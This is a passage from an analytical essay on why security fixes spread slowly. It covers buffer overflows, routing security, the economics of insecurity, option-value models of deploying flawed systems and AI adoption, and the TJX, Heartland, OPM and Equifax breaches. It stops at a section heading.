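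HTTPS itself also needs repairs. In *Keeping HTTPS Connections Safe in Chrome* (3 December 2026), Google gives certificate authorities and site owners until 15 March 2027 to replace certificates that depend on a common type of signing key, as part of a faster move to encryption that can withstand quantum computers. After that date, Chrome will show a full-page warning to visitors to sites that still use those certificates.

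### Buffer overflows, Code Red and the Gates memo

In a buffer overflow, overlong data spills into neighbouring memory. Anderson described this mistake in 1972, and the Morris worm exploited it. The remedy, checking every access to a list of data while the program runs, is older than Anderson's description. In a 1980 lecture, the computer scientist Tony Hoare recalled that a compiler he had designed in the early 1960s did this. His company later asked customers whether they wanted an option to turn the checks off for speed, and they unanimously refused.

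The industry nevertheless wrote most of its operating systems and network software in C and its successor C++, which leave these checks to the programmer. In 1996 the online magazine *Phrack* published a step-by-step guide to exploiting overflows by an author using the name Aleph One, and any patient programmer could then learn the technique.

On 18 June 2001 Microsoft released a patch for a buffer overflow in its web server. Code Red, a worm that used the flaw, appeared in mid-July. The first version spread slowly because every copy tried the same sequence of addresses. A corrected version came out on 19 July, and David Moore and colleagues at CAIDA, a research group in San Diego, counted more than 359,000 machines infected in under 14 hours. At its peak the worm infected more than 2,000 machines a minute. It also directed a flood of traffic at the White House website, whose operators avoided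 the attack by changing the site's address.

The owners had a month to install the patch. Many did not know they needed it, because Microsoft had set Windows 2000 servers to run its web server and the faulty component by default, though few sites used the component. Microsoft therefore shared responsibility with the administrators who were slow to patch.

Bill Gates, Microsoft's chairman, emailed all employees on 15 January 2002 about what he called Trustworthy Computing. He told them to fix security problems rather than add features when they had to choose between the two. Within weeks the company had stopped most new work on Windows and trained about 8,500 people in security. They then spent about two months looking for flaws in existing code.

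Microsoft also stopped installing the web server by default in Windows Server 2003, and a 2004 update to Windows XP switched on its firewall. Microsoft's compilers added a check that stops a program when an overflow has corrupted certain parts of its memory. In October 2003 the company began releasing patches on a fixed day each month so that customers could plan for them. Microsoft later reported that Windows Server 2003 had needed fewer than half as many serious security bulletins as Windows 2000 over the same period after release.

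These measures could not help customers who left old software unpatched. In January 2003 the Slammer worm exploited a buffer overflow in Microsoft's database software that the company had patched six months earlier. It infected about 75,000 machines, most of them within ten minutes. The measures also did not remove the underlying cause, which was errors in handling memory. In 2019 Microsoft said that these errors still made up about 70% of the vulnerabilities it fixed each year, and that the share had hardly changed in more than a decade.

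Languages such as Java and Rust prevent most of these errors by checking the code before it runs or by stopping the program when it goes outside its memory. Rewriting decades of C would be enormously expensive, so Google mainly used such languages for new parts of Android. Memory errors fell from 76% of Android's vulnerabilities in 2019 to less than 20% in 2025, and their number fell from 223 in 2019 to 85 in 2022. Google's explanation is that most flaws are in recently written code, while old code becomes safer as people find and fix its mistakes. By late 2025 Android contained about five million lines of Rust, in which Google had found one potential memory vulnerability, caught before release.

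### Why some repairs spread faster

Android's programmers could change languages without waiting for anyone else. A website that adopted HTTPS likewise protected its own visitors at once, even if every other site stayed on HTTP. In routing, by contrast, signing a route achieves nothing until other networks reject false ones, and a network that checks routes gains little until others have signed theirs.

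The two halves of the routing repair, signing routes and blocking invalid ones, also carry different risks. *Routing security in APAC* (2026), from APNIC, the registry for Asia and the Pacific, reports that 60.3% of IPv4 routes were valid in February 2026, but only 26.6% of its test locations blocked invalid ones. It explains that operators sign first because signing takes little effort and is fairly safe, and delay blocking because they fear dropping legitimate traffic. Signing can still cause outages. Kentik's *China Rolls out the ROAs* describes a faulty record that took all of North Korea's small internet offline.

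A few large networks have made up for much of the missing participation. According to NANOG's *RPKI ROV Deployment Reaches Major Milestone*, the biggest backbone providers refuse to carry invalid routes, which protects many networks that don't check routes themselves. IPinfo found that a typical invalid route reached two public monitoring points, compared with 595 for a route with no record and 596 for a valid one. Some traffic still reaches the wrong network. *Beyond the Next Hop* (2026) traced test traffic to address blocks with invalid announcements and found that the share heading for the unauthorised network fell only from 17.9% to 14.0% over the study. When the international carrier Angola Cables apparently tightened its checks, the number of invalid routes visible through it dropped from about 200 to about 60 within a day.

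A single authority can move fast, as it did in China. Kentik reports that signed records covered 4% of the country's routes in April 2026 and 81% by July, after the national registry published them for the main internet providers. Outside China, IPinfo found that the share of addresses in valid routes rose by 5.2 percentage points in a year, slightly less than the year before. Google has similar power over websites through Chrome, and Microsoft had it over new copies of Windows. The drawback is that everyone else has to accept the authority's decisions. Google alone decided that site owners would get about three and a half months to replace their certificates.

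Engineers are now starting to address the forged paths that signed origins cannot catch. Under Autonomous System Provider Authorization (ASPA), a network publishes a signed list of the providers that carry its traffic, so that other networks can reject paths that could not be genuine. APNIC's *RPKI's 2025 year in review* (2026) found such records for about 0.5% of networks at the start of 2026. *Seventy AS 0 ASPA objects, and the networks behind them* (Zhang, 2026) counted 4,136 networks with records, or roughly 5%, by 16 November. As with signed origins, a record does not protect its owner until other networks check it.

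## 2001 to 2026: economists on why sellers and buyers do not wait

When a network operator blocks false routes, much of the benefit goes to other people's networks. The Cambridge computer scientist Ross Anderson, in *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001), argued that computer security in general has this problem. In his view, systems are insecure at least as much because of bad incentives as because of bad technology. (He is a different Anderson from the one who led the US Air Force study of 1972.)

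His opening example was fraud at cash machines. In the United States, if a customer disputed a withdrawal, the bank had to prove that the customer was mistaken or lying. In Britain, Norway and the Netherlands, the customer had to prove the bank wrong, which was almost impossible. Banks there grew careless, and epidemics of fraud followed. American banks suffered much less fraud even though they spent less on security, because they had a reason to spend the money well. Anderson concluded that trouble is likely wherever the people who could protect a system do not suffer when it fails.

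### Why sellers ship early

Many programs become more valuable as more people use them, because users can exchange files and other companies write add-ons. Economists call this a network effect. Software also costs a lot to develop and almost nothing to copy, and switching is expensive for customers who have built their work around one product. Anderson argued that these conditions tend to produce a single dominant seller, so entering the market quickly is extremely important. He described the resulting attitude as "ship it on Tuesday and get it right by version 3" and called it perfectly rational.

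A seller trying to dominate a market also has to attract outside developers, and strict security makes their work harder. Anderson used this to explain why Windows 95 and 98 had so little protection, and why most applications could bypass the access controls in Windows NT. Gates sent his memo on security only after Microsoft had won the desktop computer market, which fits Anderson's account.

A seller who waited until a large product had no flaws would never release it. Anderson imagined a program with a million bugs, each of which would take a tester a billion hours on average to find. An attacker who tests for 1,000 hours a year finds about one bug. A defender who tests for 10 million hours a year finds about 10,000, or 1%, and so has almost certainly missed the attacker's bug. (Anderson gave the defender 100,000 bugs and a 10% chance of finding the attacker's, ten times what his own assumptions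 imply.) If only one bug in a hundred affects security, the attacker needs 100,000 hours, still far less than the defender's 10 million.

Anderson suggested that a better compiler might remove a whole class of bugs at once, or that designers could make the security-critical part of a system small enough to check completely. He doubted that sellers would choose the small design, because it would make developers' work harder.

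### Buyers who cannot judge, and losses that fall on others

Customers often can't tell which sellers are careful, so they can't reward them. Anderson explained this with an argument about used cars from the economist George Akerlof. Suppose a market has 100 good cars worth $3,000 each and 100 bad ones worth $1,000, and only the sellers know which are which. Buyers who think the odds are even will offer $2,000. No owner of a good car will sell at that price, so only bad cars are for sale, and once buyers notice this the price drops to $1,000. Software buyers can compare features and prices, but they can't easily see how carefully the code was written. A company that spends an extra year on security may therefore be unable to charge for it.

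Whether independent testing helps depends on who pays for it. Under the Orange Book standard, the US government tested products itself and relied on the results. Under the later Common Criteria, the seller pays a commercial laboratory, and Anderson thought this encouraged sellers to look for the most lenient one. He had worked on about half a dozen disputed evaluations and found none of them satisfactory.

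Some losses also fall on people who never bought the product. In early 2000, attackers used other people's computers to flood well-known websites with traffic. The economist Hal Varian observed that someone might spend $100 on antivirus software to protect their own computer, but probably wouldn't spend even $1 to stop that computer from attacking Amazon.

Companies have the same incentive. Lawrence Gordon, an accounting professor at the University of Maryland, told a congressional committee that a firm pays the whole cost of its security but receives only part of the benefit, and that even this part is hard to see because it consists of losses that did not happen (Gordon, 2007, *Incentives for Improving Cybersecurity in the Private Sector*). He and his colleagues later interviewed executives and found that companies gave little if any thought to outsiders when deciding what to spend (Gordon,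 Loeb and colleagues, 2015, *Reducing the Challenges to Making Cybersecurity Investments in the Private Sector*).

### Selling first and fixing later

*Sell First, Fix Later* (Arora, Caulkins and Telang, 2006) found that sellers do not always release software too early, although the work above suggests they do. It models a company that chooses when to release a program and how much to spend on repairing it afterwards. The cost of writing a patch does not depend on the number of customers, whereas a carmaker has to repair every car. A $1 million patch costs $10 per customer if there are 100,000 customers, but only 10 cents if there are 10 million. The larger the market, the more the seller gains by releasing early with more bugs and patching later.

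Early release also benefits customers, who get to use the program sooner. In the model, a monopolist releases its product *later* than would be best for society, and with fewer bugs. This is probably because a monopolist keeps its price high and sells fewer copies, so it spreads the cost of patches over fewer customers. An earlier version of the paper, Arora, Caulkins and Telang (2003), added a competitor. The company with the more valuable product then enters the market sooner than a monopolist would, with more bugs, but compensates by spending more on patches.

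August and Niculescu (2013) argue that early release also makes bugs cheaper to find, because users report errors. They quote Microsoft's Steve Ballmer, who said in 2002 that such reports had helped the company remove more than half of the errors in Office XP with one update. But reports work best for bugs that cause crashes, since an attacker who finds a security flaw has no reason to report it.

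The argument for selling software early assumes that the seller can fix it later. A patch costs the seller almost nothing to copy, but it protects only the customers who install it, and the Slammer worm's victims had not installed the patch. The argument is even weaker for prompt injection, because a company that releases an agent early cannot count on fixing it with a later patch.

### When waiting is worth money

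Buyers can also choose their timing. The option value of waiting is what someone gains by delaying a decision until they know more. Gordon, Loeb and Lucyshyn applied the idea to security in 2003, but the company in their example is already running its systems and delays spending on protection.

The company can hire consultants for $1 million to prevent some of this year's breaches. The consultants will save it either $40,000 or $200,000 a month, with equal odds, and after one month it will know which. If it hires them now, its expected saving over the year is $1.44 million, or $440,000 after the fee. If it waits a month, it can choose to hire them only if the higher figure is correct. It would then save $2.2 million over the remaining 11 months, or $1.2 million after the fee. Because the chance of this is 50%, the expected saving from waiting is $600,000 after the fee, which is $160,000 more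 than from hiring now.

A sensible manager might therefore leave a weakness alone until something goes wrong. Gordon and colleagues saw this in case studies of four large American companies, which sharply increased security spending after major breaches. They also suggested that a company could shorten the wait by exchanging information with others in its industry, so that it learns partly from other companies' breaches instead of its own. If the company can then predict the right monthly figure with 85% accuracy, it should hire the consultants immediately when the forecast is $200,000 and wait when it is $40,000. This plan is worth $646,000, more than always waiting.

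### A worked example

The same reasoning applies to deploying a system in the first place. Suppose a system would earn its owner $10 million a year for five years, but it has a known flaw, with a 30% chance that attackers will exploit it and cause losses of $20 million a year. This example leaves out interest and inflation to keep the sums simple.

If the owner deploys the system for good, each year brings in 10 minus an expected loss of 6. Five years yield 20.

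Now suppose a year of testing would reveal whether the flaw is dangerous. The owner gives up the first year's earnings and deploys only if the system is safe. That gives a 70% chance of earning 10 a year for four years, which is worth 28. The option value of waiting is therefore 8.

Three changes to the example alter the comparison:

| Situation | Deploy now | Wait a year |
|---|---|---|
| Deployment is permanent | 20 | 28 |
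| Owner can withdraw the system after a year | 32 | 28 |
| Deployment is permanent, and waiting forfeits 40% of later earnings | 20 | 16.8 |
| Deployment is permanent, and half the loss falls on outsiders (as the firm counts it) | 35 | 28 |

An owner who can withdraw the system gets an expected 4 from the first year and then the same 28 as an owner who waited. The year of use provides the information, so the owner has no reason to give up that year's earnings by waiting.

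Waiting reduces later earnings if a competitor takes customers in the meantime. If those earnings are 6 a year instead of 10, the value of waiting falls to 16.8. The owner should stop waiting once the delay would reduce later earnings by more than about 29%. A defence ministry that fears a rival will field a technology first makes a similar calculation.

When half the loss falls on outsiders, the firm counts an expected loss of only 3 a year, so deploying looks worth 35 to the firm. It therefore deploys, although waiting would be worth 28 to society as a whole and deploying is worth only 20.

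The 30% chance that the flaw is dangerous was a guess, as such figures usually are. If the chance is p, deploying permanently yields 50 − 100p and waiting yields 40 − 40p, so deploying at once is better only if p is below one in six. If the owner can withdraw the system later, deploying yields 50 − 60p and is better than waiting if p is below one in two. Making a system easy to remove can therefore matter more than estimating the risk precisely.

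However, removing a system does not always undo the harm. An owner can disconnect an agent from a mailbox in minutes, but cannot recover messages that an attacker has already copied. The owner may also choose not to remove it. If the flaw proves dangerous and outsiders bear half the loss, the firm earns 10 a year and loses 10, so it has no financial reason to stop, while outsiders lose another 10 a year.

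### Two answers on AI

Economists have used models of this kind to ask how fast a whole society should adopt AI. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, consider an economy whose industries can each switch from an old technology to a faster-growing new one. The new technology may turn out to have seriously harmful uses, which they call a disaster. After a disaster, some of the industries that adopted it will be unable to switch back. An industry should adopt only when its immediate gain exceeds the expected loss from being unable to switch back. That expected loss depends on how likely a disaster is, how likely the industry is to be stuck with the new technology, and how much it would lose from then on.

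People become more confident as time passes without a disaster, so adoption should start slowly and speed up later. To illustrate, Acemoglu and Lensman assumed a 20% chance that a disaster will ever happen, an average wait of 20 years if it does, and a 50% chance that each adopting industry is trapped. They set the harm in each industry at one to five times what it produces with the new technology. If the old technology grows by 2% a year and the new one by 2.6%, full adoption should take about 40 years.

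If the new technology grows by 3.8% a year, full adoption should take longer, almost 60 years. This assumes that a more capable technology does more damage when people misuse it, so faster growth also makes a disaster worse. Faster growth also puts more of the benefit in the distant future, so a short delay loses relatively little of it. In industries where the harm would be smaller than the benefit, faster growth should instead speed up adoption.

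Private firms in this model, like the firm in the last row of the table, ignore some of the harm to others, so they adopt too quickly. Industries may also adopt in the wrong order. Acemoglu and Lensman give the example of AI-made disinformation, which could be disastrous for democracy but profitable for social media companies. A separate tax for each industry would correct both problems, but regulators would need to know a great deal about each industry. A single tax rate cannot change the order in which industries adopt. Regulators could instead keep the technology out of the most dangerous industries until a set date.

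Joshua Gans, an economist at the University of Toronto, reached a different conclusion by changing the assumption about how people learn. In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, people learn about the danger at the same rate whether or not anyone is using the technology. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, calls this "lab learning". In his own model, people discover harm only through use, and more use makes discovery more likely, so they learn nothing by waiting. If they can also reverse adoption, they should adopt quickly, find out what goes wrong and stop if necessary.

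In the worked example, a year of waiting revealed whether the flaw was dangerous. If the owner can instead find out only by using the system, waiting just loses a year and yields 16. If the owner can also withdraw the system, trying it is worthwhile even when the chance of danger is as high as five in six. Above a one in two chance, the owner expects to lose money in the first year, but the information is worth that loss.

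Permanent deployment is a harder case. Suppose the owner can give the system to a share of customers in the first year but can never take it back, and the chance of discovering a dangerous flaw equals that share. The best share is two-thirds, which yields about 21.3, compared with 20 for deploying to everyone and 16 for deploying to no one.

Gans's results are therefore less one-sided than some accounts suggest. Economic Policy's *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, a summary for general readers, concludes that learning through use turns the case for caution "on its head", which is true when adoption is reversible. When it is irreversible, Gans finds that someone who expects AI to do more good than harm should still hold back a little, while someone who expects more harm than good may have reason to try a small amount to learn about it. In a newspaper-style article,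 *The Right Way to Regulate AI* (2024), Gans recommends small experiments, which reveal harms while people can still limit the damage.

Acemoglu and Lensman defend their assumption by arguing that people can gradually recognise many misuses without widespread adoption. They also acknowledge that early use might help people learn, and leave that for future work. Both papers could be right about different harms. Gans thinks learning in the lab suits medicines and building materials, which behave much the same in a trial as in ordinary use. He thinks it works less well when the outcome depends on how people respond to the technology.

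Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, propose a middle course. A regulator would first decide whether a developer may release a system at once or must test it in a restricted trial. After a trial, it would use the results to approve or withdraw the system. They argue that taxes alone would fail because developers disagree about the risks and a regulator can't observe what each one believes.

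Security involves both kinds of learning. Researchers can show in a laboratory that an attack works, as Lohn did with his altered photograph. It is much harder for them to find out that way how many people will bother to attack a real product, or what attackers will do once they get in.

### Attackers who choose when to strike

In both AI models, people grow more confident when nothing goes wrong. On Acemoglu and Lensman's figures, the estimated chance of a disaster would fall from 20% to about 13% after ten years without one, and to about 8% after twenty. That is reasonable if disasters arrive at random, like equipment failures, but attackers can wait until a system is worth attacking. Robert Tappan Morris described how to impersonate a trusted computer about ten years before Kevin Mitnick used the method, and the quiet years in between were poor evidence that the internet's protocols were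 safe.

A patient attacker can also defeat a trial. Suppose the owner in the worked example tries the system for a year and keeps it if nothing goes wrong. If attackers leave it alone during the trial, the owner will always keep it. There is a 70% chance that the system is safe and earns 50 over five years. Otherwise it earns 10 in the trial year and then loses 10 a year for four years. The expected result falls from 32 to 26, below the 28 from waiting for a reliable test.

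Some economists have added attackers to the models. Goto and Tatsumi (2016), in *Rational Theory of Information Security Battle*, treat security as a contest in which the attacker gains what the defender loses, and study when each side should move first. The standard option models also leave out what owners can do to reduce uncertainty besides waiting for information. *Real Options Models for Proactive Uncertainty-Reducing Mitigations and Applications in Cybersecurity Investment* adds such steps. An owner might, for example, pay specialists to attack the system before it goes live.

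The sums above also treat a certain loss of 1 as equal to a 1% chance of losing 100. Acemoglu and Lensman make the same simplification and say future work should relax it. This simplification may suit a large company with many small risks, but a hospital or power grid that might not recover from the larger loss has reason to wait longer than these sums imply.

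## 2001 to 2026: data breaches through flaws that were already known

The losses in the worked example were invented, but those from four large American data breaches were real. In each breach, attackers used a weakness that people had already described or auditors had already complained about.

| Organisation | Weakness known | Remedy available | Break-in | Cost to the organisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
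| TJX, a retailer | 2001 | 2003 | July 2005 | About $171 million before tax |
| Heartland, a card processor | 1990s | 1990s | December 2007 | $139 million by March 2010, of which insurers repaid $31 million |
| US Office of Personnel Management (OPM) | Audits from 2007 | Stronger logins due by October 2011 | May 2014 | Contracts worth up to $756 million, plus $4.8 million in compensation |
| Equifax, a credit bureau | 7 March 2017 | March 2017 | 10 March 2017, with thefts from 13 May | About $1.58 billion by the end of 2019, after insurance |

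### TJX and the broken Wi-Fi encryption

Anyone in the car park can pick up a shop's Wi-Fi signal, so the shop has to encrypt it. The first Wi-Fi encryption standard was Wired Equivalent Privacy (WEP). In 2001 the cryptographers Scott Fluhrer, Itsik Mantin and Adi Shamir showed that an eavesdropper who collected enough traffic could work out the key, and other researchers had a working attack within weeks. The flaw was in the standard, so it affected every product that relied on WEP.

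Wi-Fi Protected Access (WPA), a replacement for WEP, was available by 2003. In June of that year IEEE, the engineering body that had developed WEP, recommended switching to WPA, according to *Report of an Investigation* (2007) by the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada and its Alberta counterpart. The commissioners investigated TJX, an American clothing retailer, because it also owned the Winners chain in Canada.

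TJX believed that the intruder first got in through the wireless networks of two American stores in July 2005. From there the intruder reached the central servers that handled card payments and returned goods. At the end of September, TJX decided to replace WEP. It started in October and finished in January 2007. It did not notice the intruder until December 2006. It first estimated that the breach affected 45 million payment cards, but the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Annual Report to Parliament 2007* (2008) put the number at 94 million.

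The fix for this weakness was slow and expensive to roll out. The two commissioners accepted that a conversion on this scale needs a budget and planning, but they still found that TJX had taken too long. They also criticised TJX for not moving card data to a separate, secure server during the conversion, and said that better monitoring should have revealed the intruder sooner.

TJX was also storing information it did not need. When customers returned goods without a receipt, staff recorded their driving licence numbers to spot people who returned goods too often, and the company kept the numbers indefinitely. Any other unique number would have worked. After the breach, TJX agreed to convert each licence number into a scrambled value that is always the same for the same licence. It also began deleting logs from the payment servers after a day or two, which left fewer records for an intruder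 to steal. Neither measure required new wireless equipment in any store.

In its defence, TJX said it had switched to WPA earlier than most retailers. The commissioners agreed that few others had done so. The card industry's security standard did not require WPA until September 2006, more than a year after the break-in.

### Heartland and SQL injection

Many websites keep their information in a database and retrieve it with commands in a language called SQL. Suppose the dental practice's booking page asks for a surname, and the program pastes whatever the visitor types into a command to find that patient's appointments. A visitor can type punctuation that ends the name early, followed by SQL of their own. The database receives the whole command as one piece of text, with nothing to mark which part the visitor wrote, so it runs the visitor's SQL too. This is called SQL injection, and it can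 let an attacker read or change everything in the database.

Programmers can prevent SQL injection with a parameterised query, which sends the command and the visitor's text separately. The database interprets the command, with a gap where the name belongs, before it receives the text. It can then treat the text only as a name, whatever the text contains, and will probably report that it has no such patient. Programmers therefore don't have to anticipate every trick, as they would with a filter that looks for suspicious characters.

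Common programming tools already offered parameterised queries in the 1990s, but programmers had to choose to use them, and the unsafe method worked just as well for honest visitors. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), David C writes that SQL injection was first described in the 1990s and that attacks peaked around 2010, by which time many websites depended on SQL and few had protected themselves. A decade of breaches led to safer defaults, and the flaw is now rare in websites. David C doubts that prompt injection will follow the same course, because a language model has no equivalent way to keep instructions and data apart.

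SQL injection still occurs in other software. The fix always works, but programmers have to apply it everywhere a program builds a command. In May 2023 criminals used SQL injection against MOVEit, a file-transfer program, and stole data from more than 2,000 organisations.

Heartland Payment Systems processed card payments for small and medium-sized merchants. In 2009 the Justice Department charged Albert Gonzalez and two unnamed accomplices with using SQL injection against Heartland, 7-Eleven and a supermarket chain. The indictment dated the Heartland attack to about 26 December 2007 (SecurityFocus, 2009). Computerwoche, citing the court documents, reported that the attackers then planted software that copied card details crossing the network. A judge later sentenced Gonzalez to 20 years in prison for his part in the TJX break-in and others.

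Heartland announced the breach in January 2009 and said it had learned of it only the week before. Reports usually put the number of cards affected at 130 million, but they differ on whether that covers Heartland alone or all the companies in the indictment.

A remedy had existed for about a decade, but Heartland had not applied it everywhere. Its position was still harder than that of the dentist who ignores a patch. SQL injection was a well-known type of mistake, but this instance was in Heartland's own website, so no supplier would announce or correct it, and Heartland had to find it itself. An outside assessor certified in 2008 that the company met the card industry's security standard, which supports Ross Anderson's doubts about evaluations that the seller pays for.

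### The Office of Personnel Management

OPM manages personnel matters for the US government. In 2014 it held the files of people who had applied for security clearances, including details of their families.

In March 2014 the US Office of Personnel Management (OPM) learned from outsiders that an intruder was in its network. Its staff watched the intruder for two months, then forced them out on 27 May. But the House Oversight Committee's *Timeline of Key Events* (2016) shows that on 7 May an attacker had used a contractor's login to establish a second foothold, which OPM did not find. This attacker took the background-check files in July and August, personnel records in December, and fingerprints in about March 2015. OPM raised the alarm in April 2015, after a contractor spotted traffic to a web address registered to "Steve Rogers", Captain America's real name.

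The thefts affected about 22 million people. The stolen data included the fingerprints of 5.6 million people, who can't change them as they would a password (SecurityWeek). American officials attribute the attack to China.

OPM's inspector general had been reporting serious weaknesses since 2007. Federal systems need an authorisation to operate, a formal approval that follows a security assessment. The OPM Office of the Inspector General's *Federal Information Security Management Act Audit FY 2014* (2014) found that 11 of the agency's 47 major systems had no valid authorisation. Two belonged to the office that ran background investigations and one to the inspector general's own office. The auditors recommended that OPM's director consider shutting such systems down. OPM's technology office replied that it would keep authorisations current and avoid interrupting the agency's work.

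Michael Esser, OPM's assistant inspector general, told a House committee after the breach that OPM had shut down none of the systems (*Statement of Michael R. Esser*, 2015). He thought one of the main causes of the lapses was that the officials who owned the systems faced no consequences.

Taking this advice would not have saved OPM's background files, because the auditors published their report on 12 November 2014 and the attacker had finished taking those files by August. A shutdown could at best have protected some of what the attacker took later. A lapsed authorisation means that nobody has recently checked a system for vulnerabilities and formally accepted the ones that remain. The lapse is not itself a vulnerability, but it meant that OPM was running a risk that no official had agreed to.

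The weak logins mattered more. The White House budget office had required agencies to protect all their systems with smart cards by October 2011, so that a stolen password would not be enough to log in. Three years later, Esser testified, more than 95% of OPM's workstations required a card to reach the network, but none of its 47 major applications did. The attacker got in with a contractor's credentials, a kind of attack that smart cards make harder.

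OPM therefore belongs mainly with the organisations that had a fix and did not apply it. Its old and fragmented systems slowed the work, but it was more than two and a half years past the deadline when the attacker arrived. It also lacked a complete list of its servers and databases, so it could not have been sure of protecting them all.

### Equifax

Equifax collects information about people's debts and sells it to lenders. Its page for disputing errors in credit reports used Apache Struts, a free and widely used kit for building websites. On 7 March 2017 the public learned of a flaw in Struts that let an attacker run commands on the server, and a patch was available. The government warned Equifax on 8 March, and the next day the company's security team told staff to install the patch (Belfer Center).

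The mailing list was out of date, so the warning did not reach the people responsible for the disputes page. About a week later Equifax scanned its network for the flaw and missed it. These details come from *Data Protection* (2018), a US Government Accountability Office report based on documents and interviews from the company.

Intruders had already found the page on 10 March. They confirmed that they could run commands on it but took nothing. The thefts began on 13 May. The attackers found a file of unencrypted usernames and passwords and used it to reach 48 unrelated databases, beyond the three behind the disputes page. They ran about 9,000 queries, far more than normal work would need, but nothing limited the number.

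Equifax had a device for inspecting encrypted traffic that should have detected the intruders, but it needed a valid digital certificate, and the certificate had expired about ten months earlier. When an administrator replaced it on 29 July, signs of the intrusion appeared at once. The company took the affected web page offline the next day and told the public on 7 September. The final count of people affected was about 148 million.

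Equifax had a fix and tried to apply it, but failed. An internal audit in 2015 had found that the company relied on an "honor system" for patching and had no full inventory of its equipment, and Equifax did no follow-up audit. The device it had bought and the email it had written were the right measures, but the company had no reliable way to find out that they had failed.

Each organisation had also made the damage worse through decisions unrelated to the original flaw. Intruders would have got less data if Equifax had separated its databases or TJX had kept data for less time. Such measures would help even where a weakness has no fix, though the weaknesses in these four breaches could all have been fixed.

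### What the breaches cost

Equifax's breach was the most expensive. The company's *2020 Annual Report* lists $777.5 million in costs over three years and another $800.9 million in legal losses, both after insurance. The total of about $1.58 billion includes technology improvements, some of which the company would presumably have needed anyway. Equifax earned a profit of $587 million in 2017 and lost $399 million in 2019.

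Equifax's customers stayed, and its revenue rose from $3.36 billion in 2017 to $3.51 billion in 2019, although the US tax authority ended one contract. Most of the people whose data it lost were not its customers and could not take their business elsewhere. Someone who invested $100 in Equifax at the start of 2015 had $184 five years later, compared with $174 from the S&P 500 index of large American companies. A year after the breach, a critic quoted by Fortune (2018) complained that Equifax had suffered "minimal consequences". That was accurate for the company's sales, but it came before the legal settlements of 2019.

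TJX's costs came to about 1% of one year's sales. Heartland was much smaller, so its breach did more damage to its finances. By March 2010 it had spent $139.4 million, including $59.2 million to settle with Visa, and recovered $30.7 million from insurers (Digital Transactions). It went from a profit of $41.8 million in 2008 to a loss of $51.8 million in 2009. In 2010 it made a profit of $34.5 million, according to Heartland Payment Systems' *2010 Annual Report*.

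OPM had no sales to lose, but it signed contracts worth $340 million and up to $416 million to protect victims against identity theft, according to Government Executive's *10 years after OPM data breach* (2026). A legal settlement set aside $63 million for people who could show financial harm, but only about 5,000 of them received anything, and $58.2 million went back to the Treasury. The identity protection began to expire in late 2025. The main damage, which these sums don't measure, is that a foreign government probably still has the files.

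The typical incident costs far less than the famous ones. In *Examining the costs and causes of cyber incidents* (2016), Sasha Romanosky of RAND examined more than 12,000 incidents and found that a typical one cost the organisation less than $200,000. This was about 0.4% of its annual revenue, or roughly what such a firm spent on computer security in a year. The average was several million dollars because a few incidents cost far more. Both figures are based on the fewer than 1,000 incidents for which he had cost data.

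More recent estimates are higher. IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2025* put the average at $4.44 million worldwide and $10.22 million in the United States. Much of the difference from Romanosky's typical figure arises because IBM reports an average, includes estimates of lost business, and studies a few hundred organisations that agreed to take part. The largest losses, however, have grown. In February 2024 criminals entered Change Healthcare, which processes American medical claims, through a remote-access service that required only a password. Its owner, UnitedHealth, put the cost for that year at about $3.1 billion, compared with revenue of $400 billion.

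### Whether the costs changed what organisations adopted

Suppose a company like Equifax has a 1% chance each year of a breach costing $1.58 billion. Its expected loss is about $16 million a year, less than 0.5% of Equifax's 2017 revenue. If the chance is 10%, the expected loss is $158 million, more than a quarter of Equifax's profit that year. That would justify spending a great deal on security, but not giving up online databases, which the company needs to operate.

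None of the four breached organisations went back to working without the technology that the attackers had used to get in. TJX kept its wireless networks and finished installing better encryption. Equifax responded by rebuilding its systems and moving much of its work to cloud computing, a newer technology. OPM paused its security authorisations while it modernised its network, which Esser thought was a mistake because the modernisation would take years. The breaches changed how these organisations protected their systems and, at TJX, what information they kept.

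The breaches might have had more effect if the organisations had borne all the consequences. Banks had to replace stolen cards, and individuals had to watch their accounts for years.

### What notification laws changed

Breach-notification laws make the organisation bear some of that cost. California's law, the first in the United States, took effect in July 2003 and required organisations to tell residents when somebody had probably taken their unencrypted personal data. Every other state had passed a similar law by 2018, but GAO noted that year that there was still no comprehensive federal law.

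An organisation that has to notify millions of people of a breach pays for the letters and often for credit monitoring, and it can expect lawsuits. The people who receive the letters can protect themselves. In *Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Reduce Identity Theft?* (2011), Romanosky, Rahul Telang and Alessandro Acquisti compared American states before and after they passed breach notification laws, and estimated that the laws reduced identity theft from data breaches by 6.1% on average. The effect is modest, but notification is cheap compared with replacing a computer system.

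Equifax took six weeks to disclose its breach, and rules that took effect later set shorter deadlines. Since 2018, organisations covered by European Union law have generally had 72 hours to tell a regulator about a breach of personal data. Since December 2023, companies listed on American stock exchanges have had four business days to disclose a serious incident after deciding that it is serious.

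The laws also let researchers count breaches. Before 2003 an American company could usually keep a breach secret, so part of the apparent growth in breaches over the following years came from increased reporting. But the laws apply only after a breach, and do not require an organisation to disclose that it has chosen to keep running a system with a known flaw.

### The deployments that left no record

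The four cases are a selected sample. Investigators wrote about TJX because attackers stole its data. The Canadian and Alberta commissioners acknowledged that most other retailers were still using the same broken encryption, but few of those retailers appear in any official report.

Suppose 1,000 retailers used WEP in 2005 and attackers robbed ten of them. The other 99% came to no harm, but someone who studied only the ten victims would find WEP in every case and might conclude that using it led to disaster. To estimate the danger, a researcher would need to know how many organisations ran the weak system and for how long, which hardly anyone records. Romanosky's 12,000 incidents have the same limitation, because a list of incidents can show what a breach costs but not how likely one is.

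However, some organisations with no recorded breach have been breached without anyone noticing. The intruder at TJX went unnoticed for 17 months. Investigators later found signs that somebody had been in OPM's network in July 2012, almost three years before the agency discovered the thefts. A thief who steals secrets also has more reason to stay hidden than one who sells card numbers.

The four cases show that attackers use well-known flaws and that the harm can reach people who had no say in the decision to deploy. They cannot show that an organisation was foolish to deploy a system with a known flaw, because many managers who made the same choice saved money and never had to justify it.

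### Less time between disclosure and attack

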